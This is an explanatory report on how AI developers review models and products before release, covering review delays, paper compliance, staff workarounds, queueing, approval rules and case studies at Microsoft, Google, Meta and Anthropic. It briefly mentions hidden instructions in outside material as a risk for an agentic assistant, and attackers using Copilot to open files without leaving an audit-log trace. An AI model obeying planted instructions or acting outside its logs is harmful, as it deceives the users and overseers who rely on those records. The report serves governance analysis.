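# Governance failures inside AI developers: excessive review, paper compliance and staff workarounds

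## What AI developers review before release, and three ways the process fails

Internal governance is the set of rules, reviews, approvals and records a company uses to control its own AI development. It covers the models the company trains, the products it builds on them, and later changes to either. Governments have begun to regulate parts of this work, but the developer still runs most of the tests and usually decides whether to release. If its process works badly, there may be nobody else who can notice before the public does.

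Suppose a product team runs an assistant that drafts documents using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text. The team wants to switch to a newer model. Users might notice only better answers, but reviewers have to consider that the new model can fail on requests the old one handled, and that safeguards tuned to the old model may not work for the new one. Microsoft is a useful example because it has published accounts of its reviews and its engineers have described them to researchers.

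### From proposal to release

The team first works out what could go wrong. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company's staff answer a short set of factual questions about what they are building, and software then routes them to the requirements for that level of risk. Microsoft gives a closer review, called Sensitive Uses, to proposals that could affect a person's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and manage a calendar, went through that review because it can take actions as well as write text. One of the main risks its reviewers identified was that outside material might contain hidden instructions to the assistant.

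The team then runs the new model on a stored set of requests before any customer sees it, which engineers call offline evaluation. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, tries to make it misbehave. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 26 people who build such features at Microsoft and a survey of others, helps explain why this stage takes so much work. Ordinary software tests pass or fail, but a language model can give many acceptable answers to one request. About three quarters of the survey respondents reported manual effort in testing. One interviewee described engineers who expected every test to pass, on a benchmark where 63 failures were acceptable and showed the system's limits. Somebody has to judge results like these, and a completed form can't replace that judgment.

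Privacy and security specialists run their own reviews, for instance of what customer data the model receives. The team then needs approval, which at Microsoft has come from the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit that it and OpenAI had jointly set up the board's procedures in 2021. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Their teams then prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including adversarial tests and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. GPT-4 went through this procedure, and Microsoft afterwards ran a separate safety review of the model as it worked inside a product.

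By 2024 the duty was broader, according to Nahar and colleagues. Every team needed the board's approval before releasing any feature that used a language model, and had to return after each significant change, such as a change of model. It is not clear whether this was still the joint board or a Microsoft body with the same name. The board mainly confirmed that teams had carried out the standard checks. One engineer said that after changing models, a team had to rerun the offline evaluation, do the red teaming and get the board's approval, and only then compare the old and new models on live users. A manager on another product said that after a new model, or even a change to the prompts, "you have to go through everything again", but accepted that the checks were there to keep harmful content away from customers.

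These remarks show repetition, but not how many days it took or how much of that time the file sat unopened. The survey can't supply those figures either. About 40% of respondents reported trouble with changes of model, but only 182 of the nearly 13,000 people the researchers emailed reached the questions on language models.

The team releases an approved feature in stages, first to a small group and then to wider ones, so that it can pull the feature back if something goes wrong. Copilot Cowork went to a limited programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June, and its team published a document on its uses and limits. Monitoring continues after release, but engineers often have limited information because privacy rules stop them from reading customers' conversations. Some teams instead track indirect signs, such as how often the model apologises. Monitoring also has to catch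 problems that the earlier stages missed. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft then searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the log.

Teams repeat much of this work each time their product adopts a new model. Microsoft teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert review in 2024, according to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), and the company noticed that more of them involved upgrades of the underlying model. In the year to June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases.

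### Who decides, and what the public can read

The product team usually assembles the evidence, and safety specialists usually test or challenge it. More senior people tend to hold the power to approve a release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the arrangements differ a good deal. The table sets out five of these arrangements, with details for two companies from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

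| Company | Who tests or advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders | Company leadership, with oversight from a board committee |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend a decision | Executive officers or their delegates, with internal audit and board oversight |
| Amazon | The team that runs the capability tests | Senior leadership |
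| Cohere | Staff who run the final tests | Chief Scientist, on authority from the chief executive |
| Naver | A risk working group | The board or its risk committee |

Under these policies, OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisers' recommendation. Microsoft's phrase "or their delegates" lets more junior people, whom an outsider could not name, make the decision.

These policies, called safety frameworks, are published by developers and set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The first appeared in September 2023. Microsoft uses general tests of reasoning, planning and software engineering as an early warning, and runs them during and after the first phase of training, after later training, and again before release. A model that does well enough gets a closer examination, and the examiners rate it low, medium, high or critical for each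 danger. A model can be rated high for giving someone with, say, a science degree meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Such a model needs further safeguards before release, and Microsoft undertakes to pause if it can't reduce the risk enough. The framework also names loss of human control and harmful manipulation as dangers, but Microsoft has not yet set levels for either and is still researching how to test for them.

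Safety frameworks cover a few severe dangers in the most capable models. The document assistant would mostly go through ordinary product review, and its team might never deal with the framework directly. But both the framework and the product review can apply when the new model is a frontier model.

The other public document is the system card or model card, a report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards that normally appears with the release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to publishing its findings on dangerous capabilities with each frontier model. California has since made part of this a legal duty. Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance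 Framework* of May 2026, to meet Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. Where the law requires a company to follow its own framework, departing from it can become a legal problem as well as a safety problem.

### Excessive review, paper compliance and workarounds

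Excessive review delays work without making it safer, and it can be hard to recognise. In *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, Parnin, Soares, Pandita and colleagues (2023) interviewed software engineers at various companies about adding AI assistants to their products. One engineer spent a day or two reading dozens of pages of safety standards, then three and a half hours in a first meeting with an assessment coach, and left with a list of further tasks and documents. The whole assessment took two weeks of work, compared with one or two days for a privacy or security review.

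Two weeks may well be too long. But after the assessment, another engineer in the same study had to build an automatic test of the product's content filter, covering hate, self-harm and violence, before the product could ship. If that test catches failures, the time spent on the assessment had some benefit. The two weeks were also working time. The wait between requesting a review and getting a decision is a separate delay, and most of it may pass before anyone looks at the request.

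Paper compliance means completing the required documents and steps without doing the work they describe. The document assistant's team might copy the red-team findings for the old model into the form for the new one, which would complete the file even though nobody had red-teamed the new model. Honest people can also produce misleading files. An engineer told Nahar and colleagues about a product with three guardrails: the model's own training, written instructions to the model, and a filter on inputs and outputs. The researchers counted only the filter as a real guardrail and thought the other two gave a false sense of security. A reviewer who read "three layers of protection" on a form would learn little about how well the product resists misuse.

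A workaround is any way of getting work done that departs from the prescribed process, whatever the motive. A team might describe a change of model as routine maintenance to avoid a review, and Microsoft reportedly once tested a product on the public before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it. Some workarounds are breaches, in which someone knew a workable rule and could have followed it but chose not to. Others are the only way to finish a job that the rule doesn't fit. An exception differs from both because someone with authority approves it, records it and sets a time limit.

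### Why practice drifts away from the written process

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed an explanation for why organisations keep formal procedures that do little for their daily work. Governments, professions and the public expect an organisation to have certain offices, plans and rules, and having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help it do its job. But following the rules to the letter can interfere with the work, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. So the organisation keeps the formal structure on display, lets staff work as the job demands, and avoids inspecting too closely. Organisation theorists call this lasting gap between formal structure and daily practice decoupling. It can persist without a conspiracy because managers and staff can each assume in good faith that the others are doing what the documents describe.

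AI developers look like good candidates for decoupling. Customers and regulators can read a safety framework but can rarely watch a review, so a company could get much of the credit from the document alone. This is a reason to look for decoupling, as a few researchers have done inside AI companies, but it doesn't prove that decoupling occurs there.

Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel distinguish work as imagined, the job as rule-writers picture it, from work as done, the job as people carry it out with missing information, awkward tools and competing deadlines. Rule-writers can't foresee all of these conditions, so people adjust, and their adjustments are usually why the work succeeds. For example, a rule might require a new review after any significant change without defining "significant". If a team edits its prompt ten times in a week, someone has to decide which edits count.

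The two ideas can describe the same gap between rule and work but call for different responses. If the rule-writers misjudged the work, they can watch it and rewrite the rule, and they'll probably be glad to. Under decoupling, the gap is useful to the organisation, so it may adopt a better rule only for appearance, as it did the old one, without changing the work.

### A possible cycle

The three failures may also make one another worse. Long waits give teams a reason to bypass review. A team that skips a step still needs a complete file, so it writes the documents afterwards. If something then goes wrong, managers read the file and see no sign that a step was skipped. They conclude that there were too few steps and add another review, which lengthens the wait for everyone, including teams that followed the rules.

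This is a hypothesis, and the Microsoft interviews support only its starting point, that teams face the same reviews repeatedly. If it is right, the teams that wait longest should bypass review most often and should also be the ones with approval documents dated after the release. Bypassing should fall when waits get shorter. If teams bypass quick reviews as often as slow ones, the cause is probably something else, perhaps fear that reviewers will say no. A fixed launch date could also produce a queue of requests and a rush of bypasses in the same month, without either causing the other.

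Managers can also respond to trouble without adding steps. As its caseload grew, Microsoft built a workflow tool to cut what it called "unnecessary toil", and it later introduced the routing questions that match requirements to risk. Either change could weaken the cycle if it shortened the waits. The number of cases reviewed doesn't measure waiting time, because a company can review twice as many cases while each team waits longer.

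## Measuring whether review is too slow

A request for review can take three weeks because the case is hard, because nobody opens the file for most of that time, or because the product team is slow to answer a question. These causes need different remedies, but nobody can distinguish them using a log that holds only the dates of the request and the decision.

### What to record

| Measure | How to record it | What it helps to find out |
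|---|---|---|
| Requests | Count them each week, by type and level of risk | Whether demand is outgrowing the reviewers |
| Waiting time | Log the request, the first time a reviewer opens the file, each question and answer, and the decision | Where the time goes |
| Hours of actual review | Have reviewers log their hours on each case | Whether the cases themselves are demanding |
| Share changed or refused | Compare the first version submitted with the version approved | Whether review alters what the company releases |
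| Serious flaws caught | Count them against a definition written in advance | What the delay buys |
| Flaws found after release | Trace each one back to the review of that release | What the reviewers missed |

Reviewers who have to justify their work could count trivial corrections as serious flaws unless the company defines the term. The company might count only flaws that the team's own tests missed and that would have led it to withdraw the product. The count of flaws found after release will always be too low, especially where privacy rules limit monitoring.

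*Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations deliver software, suggests two further measures. One is the share of changes that need approval from outside the team, split by risk. The other is how confident staff are that they know every step from "submitted" to "accepted". A team that doesn't know the steps can lose a week before its request enters any log.

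Waiting times are most useful when compared with the number of flaws that review finds. Suppose that in one year reviewers looked at 400 small changes to prompts, which waited four days each, and found no serious flaws. They also looked at 30 changes of model, which waited ten days each, and found six. The prompt changes are better candidates for lighter review, even though each had a shorter wait. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of serious flaws in prompt changes could still be as high as about one in 130. A company might accept that rate for clumsy answers but not for leaks of customers' files.

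### Why a low refusal rate proves little

A review body's rejection rate may be a misleading measure of its performance. According to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), Britain's financial regulator studied about a million changes to firms' live computer systems. The firms' change advisory boards, the committees that approve such changes, passed more than 90% of the major ones, and some firms rejected none in 2019. The article cites this as evidence that the boards don't reduce risk.

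Approving nearly everything doesn't prove that the boards were rubber stamps, though they may well have been. Teams that know what a board will ask can fix problems before they apply, drop a weak proposal, or get informal advice first, so a board that had taught its teams well would also approve nearly everything. A high refusal rate is just as ambiguous, since it could come from careful reviewers or from rules that nobody understands.

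Early drafts can help show whether a board that rarely refuses requests is still improving them. Imagine two companies whose boards each approve 98 requests out of 100. At the first, teams rewrote 30 proposals after early comments from reviewers, and ten of the rewrites removed a serious flaw. At the second, every approved version matched the first draft, and customers later found the flaws. Because the refusal rates are identical, a company can only tell which kind of board it has if it keeps early drafts and comments. Those records will still miss problems that teams fixed without telling anyone because they expected a review. The company can ask teams about these fixes, but people tend to overstate what they would have fixed without a review.

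### How a queue grows

Waiting time can rise sharply while the rules and the reviewers stay the same. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of cases the reviewers can finish in a week if they always have work, and arrivals are the number of requests that come in each week. The result is in weeks and includes both the wait and the review. The table shows a review body with a capacity of 20 cases a week.

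| Requests a week | Average time from request to decision | Share of that time spent waiting | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | A quarter of a week | 80% | 4 |
| 19 | One week | 95% | 19 |
| 19.5 | Two weeks | 97.5% | 39 |

Requests rise by 22% between the first row and the last, and the average time rises eightfold. In every row, the review itself takes about two hours of a 40-hour week. At 16 requests, the reviewers can use spare time in a normal week to clear the backlog from a busy one. At 19.5, they have room for only half an extra case a week, so one bad week can hold everybody up for months.

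The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that nobody withdraws a request. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are very long (an exponential distribution), and that the team works like a single reviewer taking cases one at a time, in order of arrival. Capacity has to exceed arrivals, because otherwise there is no stable average. With 22 requests a week, for example, the backlog grows by two cases every week.

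Most of these assumptions don't hold for real review bodies. Launch dates bunch requests together, which makes waits longer. If every review took the same time, the wait before review would be half as long. Four reviewers who each finish five cases a week have the same total capacity as one who finishes 20, but each review then takes a day, so the total time is somewhat longer than the formula gives. The results are also long-run averages, and at 19.5 requests a week, a new queue would need years of unchanged conditions for its average total time to settle at two weeks. The formula shows how steeply waits climb near full capacity, but a company should take its actual waits from the log.

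Averages also hide the slowest cases. Under the same assumptions, when the average time is one week, about one case in 20 takes more than three weeks. Teams are likely to remember those cases when they decide whether to apply, so a company should report how long the slowest tenth of cases take as well as the average.

### Too few reviewers or too many rules

In the last row of the table, teams wait an average of two weeks. The company can cut that to 0.4 weeks, or two working days, either by hiring enough reviewers to handle 22 cases a week or by keeping the same reviewers and exempting two cases a week from review. Waiting time alone therefore can't show which remedy is right. The company also has to check what reviewers used to catch in the exempted cases.

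If cases wait for weeks, get only a few hours of attention and often turn out to have serious flaws, the company probably has too few reviewers. Studies of responsible-AI work usually find it under-resourced, so this should be one of the first explanations to check. If the problem is too many rules, a large share of requests would be low-risk cases in which reviewers find nothing, or each case would take many hours because the forms require information that nobody uses. A company can have both problems, and cutting useless rules is one way to free reviewers for the cases that need them.

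The formula does not account for overloaded reviewers checking each case less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documented this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer each month. The researchers obtained records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

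The researchers estimated how much AI raised output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person first used an AI tool. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected everybody at once, such as a holiday or pressure from the target. Output per active developer did double by April 2026, but the main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

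The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

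Waiting times can fall because cases receive less review. He et al. tracked how long it took for 90% of accepted changes to go from first saved code to acceptance. This time rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. But for changes that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because more changes skipped that kind of review. A company that publishes its waiting times should therefore also publish how much review the cases received.

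After the target took effect, changes labelled as AI-written waited about 15% longer than comparable changes for a first human look, and then took about 20% longer to be accepted. Much of the extra delay therefore came after the first look, and a faster first response would not have removed that part.

As human review declined, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little. But reverts are a crude measure of quality, because they miss flaws that nobody has noticed yet and outages that engineers fix in some other way. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Their comparison between developers doesn't cover the changes in review, since automated review reached everybody at about the same time and left no comparison group. The study also looked at code review at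 one company that was keen on AI, whereas a safety review of a model looks for harms that might never cause anyone to revert a code change.

### What surveys show about outside approval

The best-known evidence that approvals slow work without making it safer comes from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. The report sorted almost 1,000 survey respondents, who worked in or near software delivery, into four groups by how often their teams released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly the team restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. The lowest-performing group typically reported that 46% to 60% of changes failed, compared with 15% or less in the other groups.

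Respondents who needed a change advisory board or a senior manager outside the team to approve significant changes, which DORA calls a heavyweight process, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. They did find support for the idea that more approvals slow the process, which leads teams to release larger batches less often, and that these batches do more damage when they fail. An AI team could do the same by combining a new model, new prompts and a new tool into one request, which would be harder to review than three small ones. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group, which suggests that explaining the existing steps is an easy place to start.

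The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four performance measures are about speed, so a week of waiting for approval pushes a team towards the bottom group almost by definition. The finding on failed changes matters more for safety, but it too rests on a single survey in which the same people described both their approval process and their results. Companies whose software often breaks may set up boards for that reason, and DORA says that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. A board that prevented some failures at a company with unusually unreliable software could appear to prevent none. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees also did worse, and they tend to have heavy approvals and tangled systems that are hard to change safely.

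The researchers recruited through email lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on, so the sample leans towards organisations that already knew their methods. Their report often uses causal language, such as "negatively impact", but correlations from a single point in time can't establish causation.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, found something similar but drew a narrower conclusion. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no correlation with better availability (the share of time a service works), while effective change management had a strong correlation with it. Both sets of findings count against sending everything to a distant committee, but they are much less useful for deciding whether specialists should examine a new AI model before release. Engineers can often reverse a failed software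 change within hours, but a company can't take back instructions for a weapon once its model has given them to someone, and a survey about ordinary failures would hardly register a harm that rare.

### Google and Meta after ChatGPT

Google's experience in 2022 and 2023 shows how hard it is to judge a delay from outside. The company had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had a capable conversational model called LaMDA, but in August 2022 it offered the public only a limited version. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* gives several reasons for this caution. Chatbots often got facts wrong, and a single direct answer could make Google liable if it was harmful or plagiarised. It would also leave less room for advertising than a page of links. Some staff were frustrated because they thought fear of bad publicity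 was keeping good technology from becoming a product.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than a million people used it within five days. Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to a limited number of users in March.

That April, The New York Times reported that two Google employees whose job was to review AI products had tried to stop Bard's launch because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper, the head of their group altered their assessment to play down the risks. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the assessment and added risks to it, and Google said the debate was why it had released Bard as a limited experiment. Bloomberg reported the same month that one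 employee had warned that Bard's advice on scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death.

The fast track might have removed idle waiting or time that reviewers needed. The objections suggest that some reviewers wanted more time or a different decision, but they don't show how long requests had waited before the change or what reviewers caught before or after it. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that those who warned of harms had never had much power. If she is right, much of the earlier delay was a commercial decision, and faster review would have changed little until the commercial position changed.

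Google has since split up the Responsible Innovation group, which had reviewed Bard, and moved much of it into the trust and safety department, Wired reported in January 2024. In May 2024 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published its first safety framework. A September 2025 revision requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before Google releases a model that reaches one of the framework's capability levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires a safety case before large-scale use inside the company. These reviews are more formal than the process of early 2023, but the written requirements don't show how much time reviewers get.

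In early 2023, Meta employees also circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Before a launch or a research publication, they had to answer questions about the risks of publicity, including how outsiders might misinterpret the work. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, and compliance experts checked products against a 2011 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission on user data. A single waiting time for all these checks would combine time spent protecting users with time spent protecting the company's image, so a review log should record which reviewer held the file and why.

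Meta's slower approach did not prevent problems. Its chatbot Blenderbot made racist comments, even though Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was dull because the company had made it safe. Meta withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days. Meta has since turned to automated assessments to speed up its reviews. Pressure to launch can also leave too little time for review, as reportedly happened when OpenAI shortened its testing of GPT-4o in 2024.

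### Delay with a purpose

Some delays are deliberate. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage from his essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

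As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

In an ordinary review log, both delays would look like idle time, because days would pass with no reviewer having a file open. They differ from a backlog in that someone chose them in advance and gave a reason. A company should log such a delay separately, with its purpose, the work it makes room for and the condition for ending it. Otherwise a manager who wants shorter waits may cut a safeguard by mistake, or an understaffed review body may describe its backlog as caution.

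Whether a delay serves its purpose still has to be tested against its results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

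Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because, during the wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures depend on an uncertain model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland also sees value in the practice a company gets from running such a wait.

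The estimates are most relevant to the 14-day wait, which is meant to slow the cycle of AI improving AI. They are a poor test of the six-week delay, which Anthropic justified mainly by the work it would do on security and alignment. Commenting on an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. A better test of the six-week delay would compare January with November to see, for example, whether the weights have become harder to steal and whether the alignment methods catch problems they used to miss. If neither has improved by the time training starts, the delay will have done little for the purpose Anthropic gave.

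## Deciding what needs review and who must approve it

A review pays for itself when the average loss it prevents is larger than what it costs in reviewers' time and delay:

chance of a serious flaw × chance that review catches it × loss avoided > cost of reviewers + cost of delay

Suppose one release in 100 has a serious flaw, review catches half of those flaws, and catching one saves $10 million. Review then saves an average of $50,000 per release (1% × 50% × $10 million). If reviewers' time costs $5,000 per release and each week of delay costs $20,000, a one-week delay brings the total cost to $25,000 and a three-week delay brings it to $65,000. Review therefore saves money only if it delays the release by less than two and a quarter weeks.

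The review is the same in both cases, so a company that gets the second answer should try to shorten the queue before abolishing the review. It can also start the review while the team is still building, because waiting does little harm if the product isn't ready to launch.

A review log can supply the first two terms together, since their product is the share of cases in which review finds a serious flaw. In the earlier example of a year's reviews, that share was 20% for changes of model. Even with a two-week wait, reviewing those changes is worthwhile if an average flaw would have cost more than $225,000. For changes to prompts, the true share could be anywhere between zero and one in 130. If a flaw would cost $10 million, reviewing a prompt change could be worth anything from nothing to about $75,000. The log isn't enough to decide that case, so somebody has to judge how much harm a prompt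 change could do, which is probably less for rewording a greeting than for changing which files the assistant may open.

### Where the rule breaks down

The loss often falls on people outside the company. If a leak costs $10 million but the company bears only $1 million of that, a company that counts only its own losses will value the review at $5,000. The reviewers' time costs at least that much, so the company would skip the review even if there were no queue. The company should count the whole loss, but it has little financial reason to do so unless a law or a court makes it pay.

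The value of a review is even harder to estimate when the possible loss is catastrophic. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of helping someone cause a $1 trillion disaster, a review that catches half of such cases is worth $5 million. If the chance is one in ten million, the same review is worth $50,000. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, so a team that wants to launch can pick the lower one. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that a company or country could suffer only once. For these dangers, it makes more sense to set the review requirement in advance, as safety frameworks do when they tie a review to a measured capability, than to reopen the question for each launch.

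The formula is more useful for ordinary product changes, which happen often enough to leave a record. Even for these changes, someone outside the product team should set the estimates for a whole class of changes at once.

### What a second approval adds

Reviewers sometimes approve bad releases and refuse good ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) modelled how these mistakes add up when an organisation combines several people's decisions. The reviewers in their model all want the same outcome, have the same limited ability to tell good projects from bad, and report only a yes or a no.

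Suppose each reviewer independently approves 90% of good releases and 30% of bad ones. If the company requires two approvals, a good release gets through 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and a bad one 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If approval by either reviewer is enough, a release fails only when both refuse it, so 99% of good releases and 51% of bad ones get through. In general, if each of n reviewers independently approves with probability p, the chance of at least k approvals is the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n.

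The table applies this to 100 releases, of which 10 are bad.

| Approvals required | Good releases approved | Good releases refused | Bad releases approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| Both of two | 72.9 | 17.1 | 0.9 |
| Either of two | 89.1 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Any two of three | 87.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Adding a second required approval stops about two more bad releases and blocks about eight more good ones. It is worth having if a bad release does more than about four times as much damage as blocking a good one, before counting the second reviewer's time. A third required approval would stop only 0.6 more bad releases and block another 7.3 good ones, so a bad release would have to do nearly 12 times as much damage as blocking a good one to justify it. Requiring approval from any two of three reviewers stops more bad releases and blocks fewer good ones than a single reviewer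 does, but it takes three people's time.

Sah and Stiglitz show that the best approval rule depends on the projects submitted. Any scrutiny does more harm than good when almost every project is good, but requiring a larger majority for approval is better when bad projects are common or very harmful. This supports using different approval rules at different levels of risk. Reviewers in the model refuse projects, whereas in practice they often ask for changes, so many of the good releases "refused" in the model would appear in a company as rework and lost weeks.

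The order of review also affects the workload. A two-member committee in which both members read everything needs 200 reviews for 100 releases. If both must approve and the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved, it needs 184. If one approval is enough and the second reviewer sees only what the first has refused, it needs 116. But reviewing in sequence makes some requests wait in two queues, and when queues are long, the reviewers' hours saved may not be worth the extra weeks.

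### When more reviewers stop helping

An organisation with enough independent reviewers could, in theory, make almost no mistakes. Sah (1991) pointed out that complete reliability would take infinitely many reviewers, at infinite cost. In practice, the bigger difficulty is making sure the reviewers are independent.

If two of the ten bad releases contain a new kind of attack that nobody at the company knows to look for, every reviewer will approve both. Suppose each reviewer also approves one of the other eight by an unrelated mistake, and so still approves three of the ten. Requiring two approvals now lets through 2.1 bad releases on average instead of 0.9. Requiring ten would still let through two and would block most of the good releases. The company would do better to replace one reviewer with somebody who has different training, or to bring in an outside tester.

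Requiring two approvals can weaken review if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose one careful reviewer working alone would approve three of ten bad releases. Now suppose two such reviewers must both approve, but each examines only a random half of the releases and approves the rest, assuming the other has checked them. Each approves 65% of bad releases, and about 4.2 of the ten get past both. The file shows two signatures, but the company has less protection than one careful reviewer would provide.

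Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* argues against a consultancy's advice to set up at least seven committees or oversight structures for generative AI. When many bodies share a decision, the article argues, members assume that others have examined it closely, nobody is clearly responsible for the result, and any one body can stop the project. A request that has to pass four monthly committees in turn also waits about two weeks for each meeting, or two months in all, even if every committee approves it at the first hearing. And if seven bodies each independently approved 90% of good releases, only about 48% of good releases would pass all seven.

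The article reports no data on delays or mistakes, and some of the seven bodies, such as a team that responds to damage to the company's reputation, need not delay a launch. It also accepts that healthcare and financial companies may want slow approval, provided they choose it deliberately. But its point about responsibility is hard to refute. Before a company adds a committee, it should be able to name a type of flaw that only the new members would catch.

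### Choosing the approval rules

Most companies combine several ways of deciding what needs review and who approves it. One is to sort proposals into risk tiers, so that specialists review the dangerous ones and the rest go through quickly, as Microsoft does with its routing questions. The tier should depend on how much harm a failure could do, whether the company could reverse it, and how new the product is. The size of a change is a poor guide, because one line of code can give an assistant access to a customer's email.

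Another member of the team can review small changes that are easy to reverse. A colleague knows the product and can review a change the same day, but is working toward the same launch date and probably has the same blind spots. Reviewers can approve frequent, similar changes in advance. They examine a class of changes once, such as prompt edits that don't touch safety instructions, and teams can then make those changes without further review as long as specified tests pass. Software can check some of the conditions for this approval.

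For larger decisions, a committee brings in more kinds of knowledge, while a single named decision-maker is faster and can't later say that the group decided. A company can have both if specialists give written advice and one person decides and signs. OpenAI's safety framework similarly divides these roles between an advisory group and the company's leadership. But the person who decides may be under the most pressure to launch, so the company should keep the specialists' original advice on file, especially when the decision goes against it.

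A time limit makes reviewers answer, but its effect depends on what happens when it runs out. If silence counts as approval, overloaded reviewers will approve cases that nobody has read, and difficult cases are the most likely to run over. The limit puts no pressure on reviewers if silence counts as refusal. The company can instead pass late cases to a named senior person, who must decide them or find someone who can. Automatic approval is defensible only for changes that would do little harm and that the company could quickly undo.

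Some Microsoft teams had to repeat the whole review when they put a new model in an existing product, which is safe but slow. A company could instead rerun all the automatic tests each time and repeat the specialist reviews only where the model's behaviour or access to data has changed. This works only if the tests can detect such changes, and they are weakest on kinds of failure nobody has seen before.

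Teams can game all of these arrangements, and so can reviewers.

| Arrangement | How people can game it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Describe the product so that it lands in a low tier | Have specialists reclassify a random sample of low-tier cases |
| Review within the team | Swap approvals with a friendly colleague | Have outsiders repeat some of the reviews |
| Approval in advance | Stretch the approved class to cover a different change | Define the class by facts that software can test, and set an expiry date |
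| One decision-maker | Wait for a lenient deputy to be on duty | Record who decided, and compare deputies' decisions |
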